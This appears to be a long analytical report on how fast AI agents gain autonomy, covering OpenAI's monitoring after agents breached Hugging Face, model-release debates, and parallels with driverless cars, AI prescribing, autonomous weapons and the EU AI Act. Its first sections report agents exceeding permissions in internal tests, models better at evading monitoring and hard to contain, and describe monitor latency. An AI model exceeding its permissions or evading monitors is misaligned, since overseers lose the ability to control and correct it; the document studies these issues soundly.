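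OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

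OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful programs that study the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent that can take thousands of actions could therefore keep going for about an hour after the first warning sign.

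OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. If the same rate applied to the median researcher's $600 a day, monitoring would cost $120. That would pay the $100-an-hour reviewer in the earlier example for 72 minutes, which is too little time for anyone to carefully check almost 25 hours of agent work.

OpenAI responded to the breach by reducing what its agents could access and adding automatic supervision. It did not announce a return to approving each action. It also continued to use its research agents heavily. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays dates from mid-August, weeks after the breach, and experiments per active experimenter that month were the highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025.

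### Where the computing went

A second restriction had a clearer effect on Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, the top rating in OpenAI's safety framework, so the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

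Those three percentages imply that for every 100 units of computing before the restriction, Astra-class models went from about 25 units to 10, while other models went from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that when new controls limit one use of computing, researchers find other uses for it. One week at one company is weak evidence for a general rule, and the fall started from an unusual level because most Astra-class computing just before August 7 was used to test safety improvements. The shift may still have slowed progress on the most capable model, since an hour of computing on a weaker model is not a full substitute. OpenAI's total computing use barely changed, so it would have shown almost no sign of a slowdown.

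After a delay of weeks, OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the cyber finding, but restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the model was more capable and better at avoiding monitoring.

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) report that by September 1 it had temporarily halted some training because of its own incidents. Its new models that week were nevertheless less restrictive for customers. Axios reports that safeguards would interrupt medical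 and biology questions 85% less often.

These events look much more like a delay than a reversal. A two-week pause in some kinds of training is short compared with the 129 days that METR estimates time horizons take to double. A long hold on OpenAI's largest training run could matter more, but it would delay new models without reducing the autonomy of those already in use. VentureBeat's August survey is only weak evidence of a reversal among AI customers.

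### Models that stay inside

By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all, as well as how. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

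The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies didn't dispute the central concern in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Keeping a model internal stops criminals from renting it but offers much less protection against a model that exceeds its permissions, because such a model can do some of the worst damage on the developer's own network. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. Keeping a model internal also leaves fewer people able to find its faults, which can be hard even for the developer. Axios reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, was less confident in its assessment of "Model 2", which it used heavily but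 did not plan to release, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in that risk report.

Restricted access also raises a political objection. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that deciding who may use frontier models is a new form of power, and that nobody has settled who should hold it. According to Mills, some people favor a compromise in which the companies keep the models but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer might then receive a finished design or proof without dealing with the agent that produced it.

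If companies do this, public products could remain tightly supervised while internal agents work for days. A forecaster looking only at released products would wrongly conclude that autonomy had stalled.

### Tying progress to monitoring

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to become a limit on AI progress. He wrote in September that models' written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what they were doing, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defenses against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, and it does give a company a reason to keep training smarter models whenever the danger grows.

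In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

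Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could stay below the limit and still train its model into a more independent agent, or let the agent run longer between checks. A limit on autonomy would need other measures, such as how long agents work without human contact and what share of their actions a monitor can follow.

The proposal is also voluntary. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if its models reached certain capabilities, but Axios reports that it weakened the wording of that commitment in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach.

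## Driverless cars, medicine and weapons

AI companies have largely decided for themselves how much freedom to give their agents, while makers of driverless cars, medical software and weapons have had to settle that question with regulators, courts or military commanders. Each of these three fields now has both supervised and unsupervised systems. The time each took to start running systems without supervision, after the technology first worked, is a rough guide to how long other fields might take.

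### Early promises about driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and must stop safely on its own if something goes wrong. Nobody sells a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can.

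Level 2 resembles the first threshold, since the car acts without asking and the driver can interrupt it. A Level 4 taxi fleet, whose staff decide where the cars may go and deal with exceptions, comes close to the second, although each trip lasts minutes rather than days.

In October 2015, Tesla sent its customers a software update that let their cars steer themselves on highways while the drivers watched. That month, Google let a blind man, Steve Mahan, ride alone in one of its cars on public streets in Austin, Texas. Executives concluded that drivers would soon be unnecessary.

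| Date | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk: Tesla will reach complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars in 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a car with no steering wheel in high-volume taxi use by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft's president: driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
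| November 2017 | General Motors: a large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its Cruise unit began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's former car project: up to 20,000 new cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

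These are famous claims by people with a commercial interest, so they were probably less accurate than the average forecast of the time. They were also mostly wrong about how widely driverless cars would be used. In October 2020, Waymo let the public hail cars with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. A prediction of a driverless service in one American city by 2020 would therefore have been right, but a prediction that such services would be common by then would have been at least six years too early. Forecasts about software agents need the same distinction between first use and common use.

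Some developers wanted to skip the supervised stage because people were bad at supervising. In 2013, Google let employees try a system that drove on highways while they watched. Cameras recorded some of them putting on makeup, using their phones or sleeping, so Google gave up on cars that depend on a watchful driver. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its paid safety driver was looking at a phone. Both cases fit the experiments on approval prompts, in which attention faded when almost nothing went wrong. But cars weren't ready to drive unsupervised just because people supervised them badly. After Google's highway test, Waymo needed about seven more years before it could offer the public rides without a safety driver.

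### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

On September 2, 2026, Waymo began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its driverless service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, it opened San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In late October, it expanded further in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

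The best figures on use come from California, where companies must report their trips to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove. A driverless taxi saves a wage but still wears out tires and uses electricity between customers, so removing the supervisor doesn't automatically make the service cheap.

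Waymo's driverless cars can request help from remote assistants, who respond to the requests but don't normally steer the cars. In February 2026, the company told the US Senate that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each car needed help for one minute an hour, the fleet would keep 50 assistants busy, and 70 would be enough. But if 300 cars requested help at once, 230 would have to wait. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Many cars requested confirmation at the same time, and some blocked streets while they waited. Companies that plan to have one employee handle exceptions for 40 software agents would face the same problem if a shared failure, such as a payment system outage, stopped all the agents at once.

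The safety record is good. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo chose the comparison, and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap is too large for the method alone to explain. There is less evidence on deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than average.

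Tesla has far less evidence. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the company's taxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor in the car by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July. Average American drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles and kill someone about once every 80 million miles. A million miles is therefore enough to identify a terrible system, but not to distinguish a good one from an average one. "Unsupervised" here also means only that no employee sits in the car, so someone may still be watching remotely.

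Tesla runs supervised and unsupervised driving side by side. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) that Tesla's taxis carry no safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, the latest being Fort Worth on November 2. 闫 (2026), in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, counts eight cities for the ride service as a whole, including one in California. Owners of ordinary Teslas must supervise their version of the software at all times. Tesla has talked of delivering the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argues that buyers would not be able to use it at all.

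Progress was also slow in Austin, Tesla's home city. Fourteen months after the launch there, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

### The forecast for 2030

LEAP's panelists forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips would be driverless by the end of 2030. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 20% among experts, 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters. The share would have to roughly double every year for six years to reach 20%, or grow by about 76% a year to reach 8%.

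Waymo's ride counts allow a rough check of these forecasts. Waymo provided about 150,000 paid rides a week across the US in late 2024. If the ride-hailing market has stayed the same size and Waymo accounted for nearly all of the 0.27%, 357,000 weekly rides in California alone would be about 0.64% of the national market. By September 2026, steady growth would have brought the national share to about 1.0% on the way to the experts' 20%, or about 0.76% on the way to the superforecasters' 8%. Waymo would need some 200,000 weekly rides outside California to be on the experts' path and about 65,000 to be on the superforecasters'.

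Both are within reach for a company with most of its cities outside California, so the experts' forecast looks less aggressive than it did. But growth of this kind usually slows, and the share would have to double four more times. Expansion also starts with the easier cities, such as Phoenix, which is sunny and has wide streets. A taxi service that covers a fifth of American trips has to work in places like Boston in winter too.

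### What held the cars back

Regulation explains at most part of the delay. Arizona let companies test and operate driverless cars with few special conditions, while California required permits from two agencies. Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, so California's rules may account for part of the four-year gap. They don't explain why the service stayed small in Arizona, where Waymo was free to expand. The company was still learning to handle rare situations, and each new area needed expensive cars, maps and depots.

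Regulators mattered more after something went wrong. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because the state said the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service for the public. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. A field can therefore become more autonomous even when individual companies lose their freedom to operate, and a forecaster who follows only one company may wrongly conclude from its failure that the whole field is failing.

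### An eye test without a doctor

Medicine had an autonomous system before Phoenix had a driverless taxi service. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A nurse or assistant takes the pictures in an ordinary clinic. Without needing a doctor to interpret them, the software recommends either sending the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in a year.

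The company behind it, IDx, had to show that this worked where people would use it. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. Missing the other 13% of sick patients was acceptable partly because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam, so the alternative was often no test. IDx also accepted liability for the software's errors and took out malpractice insurance, so clinics didn't have to worry about paying for a decision that none of their doctors had made.

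In a study published in 2013, an earlier version caught about 97% of cases that needed a specialist, but it also flagged about 40% of people who didn't. Unsupervised use became legal about five years later, and much of that time went into improving the software and running the trial.

Use then grew slowly. American insurers got a billing code for such tests only in 2021. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that there had been about 15,000 claims under that code by June 2023, in a country with around 30 million diagnosed diabetics. The FDA had already allowed the tests, but clinics still had to buy a camera, train staff and get paid, so the approval date is a poor guide to when such a system will be in common use.

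The test also has a very small reach, since it can recommend a referral but can't treat anyone. Safin and Balta's trade-off between autonomy and reach predicts that regulators would accept such a system before one that prescribes drugs.

### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side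 effects and other medicines, and may then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment.

Utah Department of Commerce (2026) described to the state's medical licensing board a three-phase plan for reducing doctors' supervision of AI prescription renewals. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon afterward. In the third, the system works alone and refers cases to a clinician when its rules require it. This is the most explicit public schedule in any licensed profession for moving from approval of each action to autonomy, and each step depends on evidence of safety rather than a date.

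Sources differ on how much evidence Utah's pilot requires. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review of the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Medical Economics (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) report that the 250 applies to each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic says the 1,000 does too. With ten classes, applying both numbers to each class would require ten times as many reviews. Even then, 250 reviews with no serious mistake would show only that the true rate is probably below 1.2%, and 1,250 would lower that limit to 0.24%. A mistake that harms one patient in 5,000 would most likely be missed in both phases.

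Over the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without that review, the 9% they disagreed with would have gone to pharmacies. But undated slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with one another, and describe the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. The physicians whose reviews produced these figures work for Doctronic, which is a reason to wait for the outside evaluation that the state has started.

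Nonalgorithmic, drawing on an October investigation by the Utah public radio station KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter at most, far below the 72% figure from the spring. The two figures probably measure different things, since a request that fails an identity check may never get a recommendation. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

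These numbers suggest that, nine months after launch, the system had at best barely begun to work without doctors' review. If the thresholds apply to each class of drug, a class needs 1,250 requests before the system may handle it alone, so at most one class could have reached that point by the end of September, and none if only completed renewals count. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in early July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

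Licensing law caused much of the earlier delay. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe, so Doctronic could not legally start until Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules. Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must sign such an agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, which left the matter to the state, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

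The agency that signed did not consult the doctors on the medical licensing board, who Perrone reports learned of the program from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused, pointing to the physicians who were checking each renewal. Physicians will no longer check each renewal once the third phase begins.

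Nonalgorithmic quotes a more specific problem that Jaiswal and colleagues raise in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some of the roughly 190 medicines on the list require blood tests, and public documents don't show that the system can read the results. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may answer every question honestly and still have her prescription renewed. Escalation always has this weakness. A supervisor who had read the patient's file might catch the problem, but one who saw only the agent's summary would miss it too.

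Liability is also less settled than it was for the eye test. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the company's terms of service cap damages and require arbitration, according to Jaiswal and colleagues. If patients can't easily collect compensation, the company has less reason to pay for doctors' time after the state stops requiring it.

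Utah has extended the approach to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. In October, the state also authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The state is therefore starting new uses under full supervision while it considers removing supervision from an older one.

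### Weapons that choose targets

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe US policy does. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive doesn't ban them.

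What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. If a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a given area for two hours, she has exercised judgment about the place, time and type of target. She may never see the radar it hits. In the terms used for software agents, the directive allows weapons to pass the second threshold if senior officials are satisfied, and keeps people in charge of the goals.

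Autonomous defenses against missiles are decades old. The US Navy tested a prototype of the Phalanx gun at sea in 1973 and began installing it on ships in 1980. It can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a missile that appears over the horizon leaves the crew only seconds to respond. Operators can still switch it off. The directive exempts such defensive systems from the senior reviews if people supervise them.

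No army has openly made it routine to let weapons fire at people without human approval, although a crude version of the technology has existed for about 20 years. In 2006, a South Korean company unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that could detect and aim at an intruder. Its maker maintained that a person would decide whether to fire. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that armed drones able to attack without a data link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen human targets on their own. Law, military caution and the difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians explain the lack of routine use better than a lack of hardware does.

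In 2026, the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic, whose models the military already used, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to use in fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defense. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

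On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force.

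The two sides disagreed more about who could change the rule later than about what to deploy that year. A supplier's contract can delay autonomous weapons only if the customer can't easily buy a similar model elsewhere, and the speed of OpenAI's agreement suggests the customer could. Amodei's objection was also about reliability, so it would weaken as models improved.

International rules are moving more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, but those talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to three. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the mandate of the expert group discussing the weapons ran to the conventional weapons treaty's review conference in November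 of that year. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force, and any new one would bind only the states that ratify it.

### How long each step took

| System | Working demonstration | Use without a supervisor | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 2015, one passenger alone | 2020 in one area, 14 cities by 2026 | 5 years, then 6 more | Safety evidence, then cost |
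| Diabetic eye test | 2013, published study | 2018 | 5 years | Better accuracy and a clinical trial |
| AI prescription renewals | 2025, company study of a related task | Barely begun, if at all, by September 2026 | Over a year so far | Licensing law and safety evidence |
| Ship defense against missiles | 1973 | 1980 | 7 years | Development and testing |
| Guns that fire at people | 2006, detection and aiming | No acknowledged routine use | 20 years so far | Law, policy and the risk of killing the wrong person |
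| Automatic review in Claude Code | March 2026, preview | August 2026, default | 5 months | The developer's own decision |

The delays depend partly on the choice of starting date. For cars, the delay to the first public service is five years, but it is 13 if measured from 2007, when several robot cars completed a US government race through a mock town. The last row also describes a smaller step than the others, since a programmer can still watch Claude Code and stop it. The closest equivalent among cars is Tesla's highway steering, which reached owners by software update in 2015. Tesla then took about another ten years to remove the person who watches, even for a small taxi fleet. By that precedent, the rapid spread of automatic review is weak evidence that agents will soon work for days with nobody watching.

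### Why software agents might move faster

A company that wants another 1,000 driverless taxis has to buy the cars and find somewhere to charge them, whereas running another 1,000 copies of an agent takes only computing power. A changed default can also reach most customers within weeks. The second part of the delay for taxis, the expansion from one area to many cities, should therefore be much shorter for agents. But copies share their faults, so a thousand copies of a bookkeeping agent may all misread the same new tax form on the same morning, whereas human bookkeepers make different mistakes.

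Agents also produce evidence faster. In a day, a popular agent can perform the 1.5 million actions needed in the earlier safety example, whereas Waymo needed years to drive its 56.7 million miles. But harm from agents can be harder to recognize. A crash is obvious and companies must report it, while a security flaw in a program may stay hidden until someone exploits it. An agent can therefore build a long record of apparent success before its owner can find out whether the record is accurate.

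A developer can correct a dangerous behavior overnight with an update, but each new model makes the old safety record less relevant. The FDA authorized a particular version of the eye test for a particular use. If a company replaces its agent's model every three months, the version tested in a year-long trial will be out of use before the trial ends.

Nobody needs a license to release or use a programming agent, so no outside body can restrict its autonomy the way California did when it suspended Cruise. This is probably the main reason Claude Code took months where the eye test took years. An agent that writes software for a pharmacy also needs no permit, but one that decides which patients get their pills is subject to the same laws as Doctronic, however good its model is. Agents will therefore probably lose their supervisors first in unlicensed office work, and much later in jobs where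 the law reserves the decision for a licensed professional.

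## Laws and standards on human supervision

Most of the work that agents do needs no license, so any legal restrictions on their autonomy would mostly come from more general laws. The general AI laws that Europe and the United States had passed by December 2026 forbid very little. They mostly add costs through requirements such as trained overseers and published risk reports. Europe's main supervision requirements don't start until the end of 2027.

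### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a detailed rule on human supervision, Article 14, which applies only to "high-risk" systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for specific uses in certain areas. The law firm Arthur Cox lists areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Not every system in these areas is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

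The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the high-risk rules apply to an agent only if it meets the same test as any other AI system, and describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. The human oversight requirement in Article 14 therefore doesn't cover most programming agents, although programmers have loosened supervision more than almost any other group of users.

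*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not have required anyone to be able to stop it, because running a vending machine isn't a listed high-risk use.

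Many cases are less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study that could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That share may now be smaller, because the study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, and the Commission has since drafted guidelines with examples.

Screening job applications is a listed use. Suppose a company gives that work to an agent and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the agent's provider must enable her, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

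- understand what the agent can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state

She must be able to reverse a rejection, but Article 14 doesn't require her to approve each one before it takes effect. The amount of oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent could pass the first threshold, and perhaps the second, without violating it. The third would be much harder to reconcile with Article 14, because someone must keep the power to override the system.

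Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires advance confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person. The company might therefore need the recruiter to take part in rejections even though Article 14 doesn't require it.

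Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, and linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. So a company couldn't avoid Article 14 by splitting a high-risk system into several agents, or by supervising it more closely than the law requires, even if a person approved everything it did.

One weakness of the law is that it places most of the detailed duties on the provider that builds the system, not on the company using it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the company must assign competent, trained people to oversight and suspend the system if serious risks appear, but has no clear duty to set up the measures the provider specified. They acknowledge that the company must follow the provider's instructions, so a court might read the law more strictly. If their reading is right, a company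 could buy an agent that is easy to stop and assign its oversight to someone too busy to watch it.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues say late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act and let the Commission write separate safety rules for it. Article 14 may therefore never apply directly to factory robots.

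Several of the forecasts described earlier have dates so close to the new start that the duties will have had little time to affect them:

| Forecast | Date | How long the duties for listed uses will have applied | Would Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | 1 month | Only to high-risk projects |
| OpenAI: a true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Up to 4 months | Probably not, since AI research is not a listed use |
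| Gartner: agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | 1 to 13 months | Only to some decisions, such as hiring |
| Leaders in Deloitte's survey: most of their agents are generally autonomous | 2030 | 2 to 3 years | Only to high-risk agents |

Companies often prepare for a rule before it starts, so Article 14 could be part of the reason if agents spread slowly in Europe during 2027. Rapid spread that year will not show that agents can spread once Article 14 applies.

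The delay also lets some systems avoid the Act's duties. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use on the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An online timeline by SAIG gives August 2030 as the final deadline for systems that public authorities use. A company that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years if it doesn't significantly change the agent's design. But few companies will want to keep an agent on an old model for that long, and regulators will have to decide whether swapping the model is a significant change.

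The delay for listed uses lasts 487 days. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, they will grow about 14-fold over that period, before the first high-risk duties apply.

### Can people supervise at machine speed?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people could supervise agents as Article 14 envisages, even after it applies. Agents can work faster than a person can follow, and they can start other agents. An event-triggered emergency shutdown works only if somebody has specified the triggers in advance, which is hard when the agent faces new situations. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, the company has 5,000 accounts in each place and possibly no working service. Supervision also costs money and can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work without a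 person.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft technical standard for Article 14, seems to address part of this objection. Its contents list includes a clause on "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and names three kinds of oversight measure: review afterwards, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. OpenAI's internal monitoring, which gives staff 30 minutes to respond to a critical alert, resembles the second kind. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers and tests for overreliance on the machine.

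DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments on the draft until October 7. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets the European standards bodies skip the usual final vote if the consultation goes well. The standard could therefore be ready well before December 2027. Following the standard will help providers show that they comply with the Act, so its wording may determine how much autonomy high-risk agents get in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that most members of the responsible committee come from industry.

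For irreversible actions, limiting what the agent can do is better than reviewing its actions afterwards, because review can't undo them. Limits also work however fast the agent acts. A recital to the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". After the Hugging Face breach, though, companies can't assume that such constraints will hold against their most capable models.

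Agents also often don't need to act immediately. An agent can queue its irreversible actions for a person to review and carry on with everything else. In the earlier example, that meant queuing only eight of 1,000 actions a day. This doesn't work when the agent has to act at once, such as to block a cyberattack, or when the harm comes from many small steps that each look reversible. The objection is strong against live human supervision of every step, which Article 14 doesn't require.

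### Disclosure about models and internal use

Companies can run agents internally for any purpose, and the high-risk rules cover little of that use. Under separate rules for the underlying models, the European Commission can count a general-purpose model's autonomy and tool use as reasons to classify it as a systemic risk, which brings extra risk-management duties. The voluntary code that supports those duties lists loss of control as a risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found that it offers little concrete guidance on supervising or stopping agents.

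Enforcement of the rules for these models began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The answers could give regulators grounds to restrict autonomy, although the questions themselves don't restrict it.

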